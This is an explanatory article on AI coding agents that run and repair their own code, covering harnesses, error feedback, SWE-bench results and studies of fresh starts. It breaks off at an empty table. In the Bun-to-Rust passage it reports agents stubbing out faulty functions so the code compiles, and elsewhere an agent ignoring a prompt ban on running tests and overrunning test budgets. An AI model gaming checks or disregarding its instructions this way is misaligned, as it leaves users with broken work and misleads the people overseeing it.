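# AI agents that run their own code and repair it from error messages: reliability, stopping and spending limits

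## How an agent runs code, reads the error and tries again

A coding agent is an AI system that writes code, runs it, reads the output and revises the code until something ends the process. This cycle is called the repair loop. Developers use coding agents to fix bugs, add features and translate programs between programming languages. Unlike a language model that only answers questions, an agent in a repair loop runs its code before handing it over. It can keep going for minutes or days without a person watching, so anyone who relies on one needs to know how often the result is right, what makes the loop stop, and how much money it can spend before then.

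### The parts of an agent

An agent consists of a model and a harness. The model takes in and produces text, but it cannot open a file or run a command by itself. It reads and writes in tokens, which are units of text often shorter than a word, and providers bill by the token.

The harness is the ordinary program around the model. It sends the model its instructions, picks the command out of the reply, runs that command and sends back the output. Many developers call it a scaffold and use either word for the whole program. Bui (2026), in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal*, distinguishes the two: scaffolding assembles the agent's instructions and tools before the first prompt, and the harness handles everything after that.

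A turn consists of one call to the model, the command the model issues and the output that comes back. A run is everything the agent does on one task. The model keeps no memory between calls, so at each turn the harness sends it the task again along with the record of earlier turns. This text is called the context. It grows as the run goes on, which is one reason late turns tend to cost more than early ones. A model can also take in only a limited amount of text at once. The harness in OpenDev, Bui's open-source agent, shortens the older parts of the record when space is running out.

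An agent that can run any command can delete the wrong files, so many harnesses run commands in a sandbox. A sandbox is a closed-off environment that has its own files and limits what programs inside it can reach.

When a command finishes, the operating system returns an exit code. By convention, zero means success and any other number means failure. The harness passes the exit code to the model, along with any text the program printed. If a Python program crashed, that text includes a traceback, a report of the error's type and the line where it happened.

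Put together, the loop looks like this:

```
context = instructions + task
repeat:
    if turns, time, tokens or money have reached the cap:
        stop                               # EXIT: cap
    reply = model(context)
    if reply declares the task finished:
        hand over the code as it stands    # EXIT: finish
    output, exit_code = sandbox.run(reply.command)
    context = context + reply + output + exit_code
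    # no exit here: go round again
```

The cap is a fixed, optional limit. Without one, the loop ends only when the model signals that it has finished. The loop does not compare the code with what the user wanted.

### A worked example

Suppose that a shop manager asks an agent for the average sale in each region. The data are in a file, sales.csv, and whoever made the file misspelled the first column heading:

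| regoin | kind | amount |
|---|---|---|
| North | sale | 100 |
| North | sale | 200 |
| North | refund | 60 |
| South | sale | 80 |
| South | sale | 120 |

The agent does not look at the file first. It assumes that the heading is "region" and writes this script:

```
import csv
from collections import defaultdict

amounts = defaultdict(list)
for row in csv.DictReader(open("sales.csv")):
    amounts[row["region"]].append(float(row["amount"]))
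for region, values in amounts.items():
    print(region, sum(values) / len(values))
```

The script crashes with exit code 1 and prints a traceback:

```
Traceback (most recent call last):
  File "/work/averages.py", line 6, in <module>
    amounts[row["region"]].append(float(row["amount"]))
KeyError: 'region'
```

The last line means that the row has no entry under "region", and the lines above it show where the script tried to find one. The traceback doesn't include the file's actual heading, so in the second turn the agent prints the top line of the file and finds "regoin". In the third turn it changes the name on line 6 of the script and runs it again. The exit code is now 0, and the script prints an average of 120 for North and 100 for South. The agent reports that it has fixed the problem and hands over the result.

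The figure for North is wrong. The file stores a refund as a positive amount, with the word "refund" in the second column. The script counts it as a third sale and gets (100 + 200 + 60) / 3 = 120, but the two real sales average 150. South had no refunds, so its figure is right, and checking it alone would not reveal the error.

The program stopped at line 6 because that line needed the missing column. The refund caused no error because Python allows adding 60 to a list of numbers. An exit code of zero means only that the script ran to its end, so the agent has to find out some other way whether the script answered the manager's question.

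*Empowering Autonomous Debugging Agents with Efficient Dynamic Analysis* (Xiang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a real bug of this kind in Astropy, a Python library for astronomers. A function that checks whether a model's inputs and outputs are independent of each other gave correct answers for simple models but wrong ones for nested models, without crashing. The cause was a line that filled part of a table with ones instead of copying in existing values. The researchers gave the task to an agent built on Claude Sonnet 3.7, an older model. It confirmed the bug, changed some code, ran its test again, got the same wrong table and started on another change. The output showed that the answer was wrong but contained almost nothing about why. How much an agent gains from running its code depends heavily on whether the output helps explain the error.

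### Self-tests and hidden tests

Programmers check for silent mistakes with tests, which are short programs that run the code on a known case and compare the result with the expected one. An agent can do the same with self-tests, which are tests that it chooses or writes, then runs as it works.

In the sales example, the agent might write a self-test that expects 100 for South, which the script passes. It might also write one for North. If the agent has assumed that every row is a sale, it will calculate the expected answer as 120, and the script will pass that test too. This is a false pass, meaning wrong code that passes the agent's self-tests. The test and the script contain the same mistake because they come from the same misreading of the file.

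A hidden test at least partly avoids this problem. Somebody else writes it, the agent never sees it, and the evaluator runs it after the agent has finished. The script would fail a hidden test that expects 150 for North. An agent's resolve rate is the share of tasks on which its final code passes the hidden tests.

### SWE-bench Verified

Much of the research on repair loops uses SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 coding tasks. OpenAI presented it in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) as a cleaned-up version of the earlier benchmark SWE-bench. Each task comes from a problem that a user or developer reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, and that the project's developers then fixed. The agent receives the report and the project's code from before the fix, but not the tests used to check its work.

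After the agent finishes, the evaluator runs two sets of tests on its code. The first set failed before the developers' fix and passed after it, so it shows whether the agent has solved the reported problem. The second set passed both before and after the fix, so it shows whether the agent has broken something else. A task counts as resolved only if the code passes both sets.

Hidden tests can be wrong too. One task in the original SWE-bench concerned a setting that scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, accepted and then ignored. To pass, an agent had to produce a warning in the exact words the developers had agreed on in a discussion it could not see. To remove such cases, OpenAI had 93 Python developers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three reviewers for each, and threw out the 68.3% in which at least one reviewer found a serious flaw. Most of the 500 tasks kept are small. The reviewers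 estimated that 196 would take a developer less than 15 minutes and only 45 would take more than an hour.

The benchmark has since stopped being a useful measure of the best models. GPT-4o resolved 33.2% of the tasks in August 2024, and by early 2026 the top score was 80.9%. That February, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended a different benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI had re-examined the tasks that models often failed, about 27.6% of the set, and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject working fixes. These flawed tasks make up roughly a sixth of the whole benchmark, so a score of 81% was probably near the limit for a model that had not seen the answers. Some models had seen them, because the tasks and their solutions are public and had ended up in training data.

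A high resolve rate on SWE-bench Verified is therefore weak evidence of what a current model can do on unfamiliar code. Experiments that run the same model on the same tasks and change one thing about the loop are more reliable, because the faulty tests affect both sides of the comparison. Contamination can still distort the results. A model that remembers the fix has less use for error messages, so an experiment may understate how much they help.

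Scores also depend on the harness, the program around the model. OpenAI noted that GPT-4 resolved from 2.7% to 28.3% of the tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the benchmark, depending on the harness. Epoch AI, a research group, thinks the harness affects a result on SWE-bench Verified as much as the model does. Resolve rates from different harnesses are therefore difficult to compare.

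### From Self-Debugging to today's agents

Several projects tried versions of the repair loop in 2023. In Self-Debugging, a model explained its own code in plain language and compared the explanation with what happened when the code ran. After a failed attempt, Reflexion had the model write a note on what went wrong and added the note to the context of the next attempt. Auto-GPT, an open-source program, let GPT-4 repeatedly choose its own next step towards a goal that the user had typed in once. Xiang and colleagues count Self-Debugging among the works that established self-correction from execution results, which is now the main debugging method in many leading agents.

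In 2024 CodeAct had models act by writing executable code, whereas earlier agents had mostly picked from a fixed list of actions. SWE-agent gave the model commands for searching, viewing and editing files and tested it on SWE-bench. Products followed, including Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which Bui credits with leading a move from code editors to the terminal, the text window where developers type commands. Every major AI company now offers an agent of this type.

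These agents now take on work that would fill much of a skilled person's day, though they still fail often. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers tasks that the company's researchers give to agents. In October 2026, agents working without human help completed an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives estimated success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that some of the improvement since March may come from researchers learning what to delegate.

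*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes the repair loop on a much larger job, moving Bun, a set of tools for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Sumner works at Anthropic, which owns Bun, and used the company's model Claude. The original had 535,496 lines, and the port took 11 days, with about 64 copies of Claude working at once at the peak. The first complete draft did not run. At one stage the compiler, the program that turns source code into something a machine can execute, reported about 16,000 errors, and the harness divided them among the agents as a list of jobs. Later, the agents worked from failing tests in the same way.

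Some agents got rid of compiler errors by replacing the faulty functions with empty ones that compile but do nothing. Sumner had to change the instructions to stop this. Bun's whole test suite passed on every platform before the new version replaced the old one in the main codebase, but the new version still had 19 known regressions (things that used to work and no longer did). In one of them, a necessary step was inside a check that Rust leaves out of release builds, so the code worked in the version developers use for debugging but failed in the version for users.

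### How a run ends

The pseudocode has two exits, but a run can end in four ways:

- The agent declares the task finished and the code is correct. In the sales example, it notices the refund and reports 150 for North.
- The agent declares the task finished and the code is wrong. It reports 120. The exit code is still zero and the closing message may be just as confident, so the manager cannot tell this ending from a correct one without checking the figures.
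- The harness stops the run at a cap. The script may be broken or half repaired at that point, or it may already be correct if the agent was still rechecking it.
- Nothing stops the run until someone intervenes. An agent that keeps rearranging the layout of the averages, under a harness with no cap, goes on using tokens until the manager notices and shuts it down.

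## How much the error output helps

How a run ends depends partly on what the agent can learn from its failures. The output may point to the faulty line or give no sign that anything is wrong. In experiments on newly written programs, models improved a great deal when they saw the output and tried again. But agents fixing bugs in established projects did almost as well when researchers stopped them from running code.

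### What each kind of output reveals

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TraceCoder*, use the example of a function that should return only the strictly positive numbers in a list. It has a small mistake, which lets zero through:

```
def get_positives(numbers):
    return [x for x in numbers if x >= 0]
```

Small changes to this example produce most of the kinds of output that an agent meets.

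If the model leaves out a closing bracket in a function, Python reports a syntax error without running the file. The message gives the line and the missing bracket, so the repair is easy. It doesn't show what the function does, because none of it has run.

An exception comes from code that has started running. For example, if a list contains the text "3" instead of the number 3, a comparison that expects numbers fails. The traceback identifies the line and includes a message that Python can't compare text with a whole number. The model can infer that the program worked up to that line and that some item has the wrong type, but the traceback doesn't show which item it is or how the text got into the list.

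Tests usually report failure through an assertion, a line that stops the program unless some condition holds. Suppose a test gives the function the list [0, 1, -1] and expects [1], but the function returns [0, 1]. The assertion fails, and the model now has the result the function should have returned, which a crash doesn't supply. It still has to work out the cause, which is easy in a two-line function. In a large program, the mistake may be several files away from where the wrong result appears.

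A record of variable values, often called a trace, helps to close that distance. For this function it might look like this:

```
num=0     num >= 0 is True     keep
num=1     num >= 0 is True     keep
num=-1    num >= 0 is False    drop
```

The first line shows zero getting through the filter. Agents can produce such records themselves by adding print statements. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) points out that the temporary tests agents write also let them inspect a program's behaviour by printing values.

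An interactive debugger, such as Python's standard pdb, lets the agent pause a program at a chosen line, print any variable and then continue one step at a time. *debug-gym* (Yuan, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that used pdb on an error like the one in the sales script. The agent paused the program at the line that crashed and printed the column names to find the right one. A debugger can reveal as much as any trace, but the model has to decide where to look, and each command takes a turn.

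The agent gets the least help when its code runs without errors but produces the wrong output. If it calls the function without a test, Python prints [0, 1] and no error message. As with the sales averages, the model has to detect the mistake itself, here by checking the output against the task's requirement for strictly positive numbers.

### Gains on newly written programs

*CodePDE* (Li, Marwah and colleagues, 2025) had 16 models write programs to solve partial differential equations, which describe how quantities such as heat or fluid speed vary over space and time. Whenever a program crashed, the harness sent the model the error trace, the failed code and the original task, for up to four rounds of debugging.

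On average, 41% of the solvers ran successfully on the first attempt and 84% after debugging. The equations for compressible fluids were especially difficult, with only 16.6% of solvers running on the first attempt. Several leading models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got above 90% overall after debugging.

Li and colleagues call these solvers "bug-free", meaning only that the code runs. They measured accuracy separately, and on one of the five families of equations every model's solvers were less accurate than a conventional solver. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of the error messages from that of having five attempts instead of one. Some of the solvers might have worked on a second try without any feedback.

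Other researchers have tested whether models do better when they can also see what happened inside the program. *Debug like a Human* (Zhong, Wang and Shang, 2024) describes LDB, an early system that gives models this information. LDB divides a program into basic blocks, which are stretches of code with one entry, one exit and no branches in between. It then runs a failing test and records the values of the variables after each block. The model judges whether each block did what the task required, then rewrites the program. LDB repeats these steps until the program passes the available tests, up to a limit of ten rounds.

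With GPT-3.5, LDB raised the share of correct programs on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, from 73.8% to 82.9%. The same model achieved most of that gain without recorded values when it used Self-Debugging and explained its code line by line, reaching 81.1%, or three fewer problems solved. Zhong and colleagues did not test plain error messages separately, so their results can't show how much recorded values add to error messages.

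More detail isn't always better, though. They found that recording the variables after every line gave worse results than recording them after every block, perhaps because a single line is too small to judge by itself.

TraceCoder gives a clearer answer, because Huang and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time. One prompt has the model insert print statements into the failing program. A second has it study the trace and plan a repair, and a third has it edit the code. The system allows up to five repairs. With Gemini 2.5 Flash on BigCodeBench, a benchmark of realistic Python functions, the results were:

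| What the model received | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No feedback, first draft only | 53.8% |
| Test failures | 75.1% |
| Test failures and a planning step | 78.5% |
| Test failures, a planning step and traces | 89.0% |

Ordinary test failures therefore accounted for about 21 percentage points and traces for about another 10. Extra attempts alone don't seem to explain gains of this size. On ClassEval, a harder benchmark in which each task requires a group of related functions, the same model solved 54% of tasks when given six independent attempts, only one of which had to pass. TraceCoder, with one draft and up to five repairs, solved 82%.

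These figures probably overstate what an agent would gain in ordinary use, because the tests that guided the repairs appear to be the same ones that scored the final code. The benefit also varied by model. On BigCodeBench, TraceCoder beat Self-Debugging by 11 points with Gemini 2.5 Flash but by only one point with Qwen-Plus.

Even with traces and known targets, mistakes that cause no crash were the hardest to remove. On BigCodeBench, 6.3% of the full system's programs still gave wrong answers and 4.2% still crashed.

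### Whether agents need a debugger

A debugger should let an agent get the same values without filling the program with print statements. Yuan and colleagues tested pdb, the Python debugger, on SWE-bench Lite with agents that could also view files, rewrite code and run the tests. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent solved 37.2% of the tasks without pdb, 48.4% with it from the start, and 52.1% when it became available only after five rewrites. With GPT-4o, the rate fell from 19.1% to 17.2% when the agent had pdb from the start, but rose to 23.6% when it got pdb later.

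There are two reasons for caution about these gains. The agents could read the benchmark's own tests, which most experiments on SWE-bench hide. They also had no general command line, so an agent without pdb could print a variable only by using one of its ten permitted rewrites to add a print statement.

Pdb adds much less when the agent can already run any command. When Xiang and colleagues gave it to such an agent, also running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the resolve rate on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 55.0% to 55.8%, while the average cost per task rose from $1.02 to $1.62. Each debugger command required a model call but revealed only a small piece of the program's state. The agent tried pdb in 191 tasks and gave up on it in 53% of them. On the silent Astropy bug, it issued 29 debugger commands without clear progress.

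Each turn costs money, so the researchers then built a debugger in which a single command returns a function's inputs, the lines it ran, the variables each line changed and the value it returned. In the Astropy case, this shows the exact line that causes the error. With this tool, the agent resolved 63.8% of the tasks at an average cost of $1.28. Qwen3, a weaker model, improved only from 29.2% to 31.4% and used the tool much less often.

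Two later papers suggest that a conventional debugger adds little to what an agent can learn by running the program. *Pdb or Not to Be* (2026) compares an agent that uses pdb with one that uses a normal command line, keeping the model, prompts, budgets and other tools the same. Two runs of the command-line agent solved more tasks between them than one run of each agent did. Giving one agent both tools had no apparent benefit.

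*Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?* (2026) covers only finding the faulty code. When the debugger was optional, agents used it in at most 6.2% of attempts on programs the researchers altered. Two models, Luna 6 and Qwen 3.8, still gained 1.5 and 1.3 points from having tools, mostly by running the program. Encouraging the agents to use the debugger added at most another 0.6 points.

### What happens when agents can't run code

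Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *To Run or Not to Run*, asked whether agents that fix bugs need to run code. They began with 7,745 public runs from the SWE-bench leaderboard, produced by four harnesses and twelve models. The agents ran tests 8.8 times per task on average. GPT-5.2 in Mini-SWE-agent ran them twice per task, and Claude 4 Sonnet in OpenHands almost 19 times.

On average, 57.9% of the test runs succeeded, and the success rate was higher late in an agent's run than early on. The agents may have been using the output to improve their code, or they may have tended to stop soon after a test passed. We therefore can't tell from the public runs whether testing helped.

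The researchers therefore ran an experiment with 3,000 repair attempts. Three agents worked on the same 200 tasks, half from SWE-bench Lite and half from SWE-bench Verified. The agents were Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.2, and the open-source OpenCode with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a much smaller model. Each agent attempted every task under five conditions:

- **Forbidden:** the prompt told the agent not to run tests or project scripts, and the sandbox lacked the other software that the project needed.
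- **Budget of one:** the prompt allowed one point of execution, with a test command costing 1 point and a script 0.3.
- **Budget of three:** the prompt allowed three points at the same prices.
- **Cost warning:** the agent could run anything but had to keep the cost in mind.
- **Unlimited:** the prompt set no restriction.

The resolve rates, in percent, were:

| Agent and benchmark | Forbidden | Budget of one | Budget of three | Cost warning | Unlimited |
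|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Lite | 63 | 61 | 62 | 63 | 64 |
| Claude Code, Verified | 64 | 64 | 65 | 67 | 67 |
| Codex, Lite | 74 | 68 | 69 | 71 | 73 |
| Codex, Verified | 73 | 72 | 73 | 71 | 75 |
| OpenCode, Lite | 7 | 14 | 7 | 9 | 6 |
| OpenCode, Verified | 13 | 17 | 11 | 13 | 14 |

The two commercial agents' success rate was on average 1.25 percentage points lower when they were forbidden to execute code than when they had unlimited access to execution. The difference was not statistically significant, meaning that chance could easily have produced it. Across all three agents, 547 of the 600 agent-task pairs had the same result under both conditions. The agent solved the task only with execution in 29 pairs and only without it in 24.

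Claude Code used 56 to 62% fewer tokens and took about half as long when it couldn't run code. Codex used only about 1 to 13% fewer tokens. Banning code execution also spares developers from setting up a working environment for each project, which can take a lot of work.

Lin and colleagues examined why execution made so little difference. The commercial agents rarely needed it to find the bug. On tasks they solved both with and without execution, they edited a correct file more than 95% of the time either way. In 54 to 66% of their attempts, they made only one edit, so they never revised their first fix.

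When the first fix was wrong, the agents' own tests often failed to reveal it. The researchers examined tasks that an agent failed both with and without execution, and on which it tested its changes. Claude Code passed at least one of its own checks in 81% of these cases, and Codex did in all of them. These figures count any pass during the run, even if another test failed later, so they are an upper limit on how often the agent had good reason to treat the task as finished. OpenCode usually couldn't get its own tests to pass, and passed a check in only 11% of such cases.

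### Limits of the experiment

The ban on execution relied partly on a prompt instruction, which Claude Code did not always follow. It tried to run tests about 0.8 times per task, and about half of those attempts gave it a usable result. To check whether this mattered, the researchers repeated the Verified tasks with test commands blocked in Claude Code's settings. It resolved 63% of them, compared with 67% when execution was unlimited.

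The budgets limited test runs even less reliably. Claude Code attempted more than six test runs per task when its prompt allowed one. On SWE-bench Lite, OpenCode ran more tests and used more tokens with a budget of one run than with no limit. The table's three middle columns therefore compare instructions more than amounts of execution.

Lin and colleagues suggest that OpenCode did best with a budget of one because unlimited test output filled up its small context. But there were more test runs with that budget than with no limit, which doesn't fit their explanation, so the wording of the prompt may have played a part.

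The experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit from execution. Each row of the table covers 100 tasks, so a real difference of a few points could easily go unnoticed. The researchers could rule out a difference of more than five points in either direction for only one of the six rows, Codex on Verified. Claude Code did better with execution in every overall comparison, by between 1 and 4.8 points.

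The fixes may also have been in some of the models' training data. Only 24% of Claude Code's fixes and 1% of Codex's were identical with and without execution, which suggests that the models were not simply reproducing memorized fixes. They may still have memorized roughly where a bug was. The researchers note that OpenCode's model finished training before SWE-bench Verified came out, but the tasks and their fixes were public before then.

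### Why the results differ

Feedback helps only when the first draft is wrong, the output reveals the mistake, and the model can repair it. CodePDE met these conditions unusually well. On average, 59% of first drafts failed, running the code exposed the failures, and the models repaired nearly three-quarters of the failed drafts.

Claude Code failed 36 of 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified when it couldn't run code. With unlimited execution, it solved nine of those but failed six that it had solved without execution. Some of these gains and losses are probably due to chance, because an agent rarely does exactly the same thing twice.

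The type of task explains much of this difference. Writing an equation solver from scratch creates many opportunities for crashes. Most SWE-bench tasks are small repairs to working programs, and the user's report may already include the error message that the agent would otherwise have to run the code to get.

The experiment included too few complicated bugs to show whether execution helps more with them. Only 13 of the Verified tasks needed changes in four or more separate places, and Claude Code solved six of them without execution and three with it. Lin and colleagues say that running code may be more useful for slow programs and security flaws, where the problem may appear only while the program is running.

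The source of the tests probably matters just as much. In TraceCoder's experiments, the benchmark supplied the tests, so a failure gave the model new information about what the user wanted. The agents in the ban experiment mostly had to choose or write their own tests, which can repeat an agent's misreading of the task. The port of Bun to Rust was closer to TraceCoder's experiments, because the agents could use the old version's test suite.

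An agent needs less feedback when its model already knows the code. SWE-bench uses well-known projects such as Django, and models have probably seen a lot of their code in training, so they can often find the right file by reading. An agent doesn't have this advantage with a company's private code, so it may depend more on what it learns by running the program.

Stronger models also make fewer mistakes for feedback to correct. When GPT-3.5 used LDB to debug its own HumanEval programs, the share that were correct rose by 9.1 percentage points, compared with 2.4 points when it debugged programs written by the stronger GPT-4. But a model has to be good enough to understand the output. StarCoder, which solved only 39% of the problems at first, gained 0.6 points from LDB, even though it had the most mistakes to fix.

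## What repeated attempts add, and when to start over

When a repair fails, an agent can revise the code again or discard the failed attempts and start over from the task description alone. Many agents only revise. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a survey of coding agents' source code, finds that six of the nine agents whose model directs the work, including OpenHands and Codex CLI, never make a separate second attempt. Whether it is better to keep revising depends on how quickly successive repairs become less useful and how much useful work starting over would discard.

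### Why later repairs achieve less

Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, gave seven models up to four repairs on each of the 164 HumanEval problems. The smallest was Llama 3.1 8B, which has 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the group also included Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. After each failure, the model received the problem, its last program and the error message. In total, 229 first drafts failed. The repairs then went as follows:

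| Repair | Programs still failing | Fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 229 | 78 | 34% |
| Second | 151 | 21 | 14% |
| Third | 130 | 16 | 12% |
| Fourth | 114 | 4 | 4% |

The first two repairs produced 99 of the 119 fixes. On MBPP, another set of short Python problems, the models gained more from repair, but later attempts again added less. Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 63.8% to 86.8% with its first repair and gained only 0.4 points from its fourth.

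One reason is that the models fix the easy mistakes first, which leaves harder ones for later attempts. On HumanEval, they eventually fixed about 77% of the programs that used an undefined name, but only about 45% of those that ran and gave a wrong answer.

This can produce a steep decline even if the model never gets worse. Suppose 100 programs fail, and each repair attempt has a 50% chance of success on 40 of them and no chance on the other 60. On average, the first round of repairs fixes 20 of the 100 programs, the second fixes 10 of the remaining 80, and the third fixes 5 of the remaining 70, so the share fixed drops from 20% to 7%.

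The failed attempts may also do harm by staying in the context, where they can lead the model to repeat the same mistake. Starting over removes them but doesn't make a hard problem easier, so it helps more when the failed attempts, rather than the problem's difficulty, are the main cause of failure.

### The Debugging Decay Index

Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, describe the decline with an exponential curve:

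E(t) = E₀ · exp(−λt)

Here t is the number of repair attempts and E(t) is how effective attempt t is. E₀ is the initial effectiveness, the share of problems the first draft solves. The decay rate λ (lambda) sets how fast effectiveness falls. The half-life, the number of attempts it takes for effectiveness to halve, is ln 2 / λ.

For the model Qwen2.5-Coder, λ is 0.46. The natural logarithm of 2 is about 0.693, so the half-life is 0.693 / 0.46, or about 1.5 attempts. On this curve, effectiveness falls to a quarter after 3 attempts and an eighth after 4.5. GPT-3.5 Turbo had the fastest decline, with a half-life of about half an attempt.

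The same curve can be used to choose when to start over. Replacing ln 2 with ln 5 gives the number of attempts after which effectiveness has dropped by 80%, because a fifth of it then remains. For Qwen2.5-Coder, that is 1.609 / 0.46 = 3.5 attempts, which Adnan and Kuhn round up to 4.

The tests covered 18 models on HumanEval's short problems. Most of the models were small, and many were already old. The curve fitted poorly for three of them, including a version of GPT-4. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had no curve because it solved 93.9% of the problems with its first drafts and essentially all the rest within two attempts, leaving too few data points. Each curve rests on six points at most, so even a good fit is only modest evidence that the decline is exponential. The index also doesn't distinguish between a model's repairs getting worse and the remaining problems being harder.

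### Fresh starts within a budget of six attempts

Adnan and Kuhn then tested fresh starts on nine of the models. Every model had six attempts per problem, counting the first draft. In one condition it kept repairing the same code. In the other two, the harness cleared the conversation once the curve predicted that effectiveness had dropped by 50% or by 80%, and the model used its remaining attempts on a new program. The shares of problems solved, in percent, were:

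| Model | No fresh start | Fresh start at 50% loss | Fresh start at 80% loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Instruct | 54.3 | 62.8 | 57.3 |
| CodeGemma 7B | 66.5 | 72.0 | 70.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.6 | 82.3 | 81.7 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 82.3 | 86.6 | 85.4 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 84.1 | 92.1 | 90.2 |
| Codestral 22B | 89.0 | 88.4 | 91.5 |
| Phi-4 14B | 93.3 | 93.9 | 96.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 94.2 | 95.1 | 94.5 |
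| Devstral 24B | 94.5 | 93.9 | 95.1 |

The later fresh start helped all nine models. The earlier one helped seven, but the other two each solved one problem fewer. Fresh starts didn't need more tokens, and DeepSeek-Coder-V2's token use fell from about 108,000 to 89,000.

Adnan and Kuhn credit the timing of the fresh starts for these gains, but they did not test other timings, such as starting over after every failure. The results are good evidence that these models benefit from starting over, but they don't show that the formula finds the best time to do it.

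### Repair compared with new samples

A harness that starts over after every failure is drawing new samples rather than repairing code. The model writes several programs independently, and the harness keeps one that passes a test. Any claim that repair helps should be checked against this alternative, because a second try can succeed by luck alone.

*Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) compared repairing programs with sampling new ones, using Code Llama, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Both methods got the same number of programs per task. On APPS, a set of interview and competition problems, GPT-4 did best with many first drafts and few repairs of each. Ten drafts with one repair each had a success rate 1.05 times that of 20 new samples, while two drafts with ten repairs each had 0.97 times the rate of 22 new samples.

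Better diagnoses also led to more successful repairs. In this system, the model had to explain why its program failed before rewriting it, and weaker models repaired more programs when a stronger model wrote the explanation. The researchers also asked 16 people to explain why 40 of GPT-4's programs failed. GPT-4's repairs succeeded 33.3% of the time with its own explanations and 52.6% with the human ones. GPT-4's explanations were plainly inaccurate in 32 of 80 cases, compared with 7 of 80 for the human explanations.

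Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, separated the parts of the feedback more carefully, using small versions of Qwen2.5-Coder on 378 short Python tasks. Each model had up to eight retries, under four conditions. The shares of tasks solved, in percent, were:

| What the model received on each retry | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task only | 74.9 | 77.8 | 82.0 |
| The task, the failed program and a note that it was wrong | 68.8 | 70.9 | 80.2 |
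| The task, the failed program and the test output | 68.8 | 73.5 | 81.0 |
| The same, with an instruction to diagnose the failure first | 68.8 | 74.3 | 82.8 |

The two smaller models did best when they saw nothing of their earlier attempt. Showing test output had no detectable benefit over just saying that the program was wrong. The smallest model solved 56.6% of the tasks with its first drafts. Repair with test output added 12 points to that, but starting fresh added 18, so comparing repair only with no retries can make it look helpful even when fresh starts work better. The same caution applies to CodePDE's gains from debugging.

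Arimbur compared repair with new samples on four mostly larger models, allowing five programs per problem. New samples did better with Llama 3.1 8B (79.9% against 76.8%). Repair did better with Llama 3.3 70B (93.3% against 90.9%) and Llama 4 Scout (89.6% against 86.0%). Qwen3 32B scored 92.7% both ways. The differences amount to a few problems, and the new samples also used a more random setting for choosing words, so the comparison isn't exact.

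In Arimbur's experiment, repair used 11% to 54% fewer tokens than the other method. This probably overstates the savings, because repair stopped at the first success while the other method appears to have generated all five samples for every problem. In Verma's experiment, all four conditions stopped at the first success, and fresh starts used the fewest tokens.

Both sets of results suggest that seeing a failed program hurts stronger models' performance less. In Verma's experiments, which also covered the DeepSeek-Coder family, it lowered the weakest model's score by 13.8 points and the strongest model's by 1.9. A strong model's failed program is often nearly right, so it is a better starting point than a weak model's.

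### How earlier errors affect later attempts

Verma attributes the harm to anchoring, a tendency to stay close to the previous answer. When the prompt included the failed program, 33% to 68% of retries were almost identical to it, compared with 2% to 14% when the prompt included only the task. Adding correct solutions from other tasks to the prompt had no measurable effect, which suggests that the extra length wasn't the problem.

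Something similar happens outside programming. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words, each with a number. At every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The models could do a single step almost perfectly but made more mistakes as the task went on.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain only correct answers or a chosen share of wrong ones, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect they call self-conditioning. Their explanation is that training teaches a model to produce the likely continuation of a text, and a record full of mistakes makes another mistake more likely.

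Larger models handled long records better, but their size did not protect them from errors in the record. Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, which each have hundreds of billions of parameters or more, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the record was correct, but got worse as errors in it increased. Telling models to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem, while removing the earlier turns reduced it.

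Reasoning models, which write out intermediate thoughts before they answer, behaved differently. With reasoning switched on, the Qwen3 models' accuracy did not fall, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results, may have made the models focus on completing the task instead of continuing the text. The harness also removed the thoughts from earlier turns, so the model worked out each new answer separately.

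An agent's context usually holds its failed code, so self-conditioning could make a repair loop worse. But adding numbers is much simpler than fixing software, and the models in this experiment got no message when an answer was wrong, whereas an agent in a repair loop often gets one. The finding about reasoning models makes it less likely that old errors do as much damage to current agents, most of which use such models, though it comes from one family of models on one artificial task.

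### Training on execution feedback

Developers can also train a model to make better use of failures. Gehring, Zheng and colleagues (2024) did this in *RLEF* with two Llama 3.1 models and a large set of programming competition problems. Each model wrote a program, and the harness ran it on a few public tests and returned any failures. The model had three attempts in total. The reward then depended on hidden tests and was positive only if the final program passed every test.

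The researchers compared three independent programs with one draft and up to two repairs, before and after training. The shares of test problems solved, in percent, were:

| Model | Three independent programs | One draft and up to two repairs |
|---|---|---|
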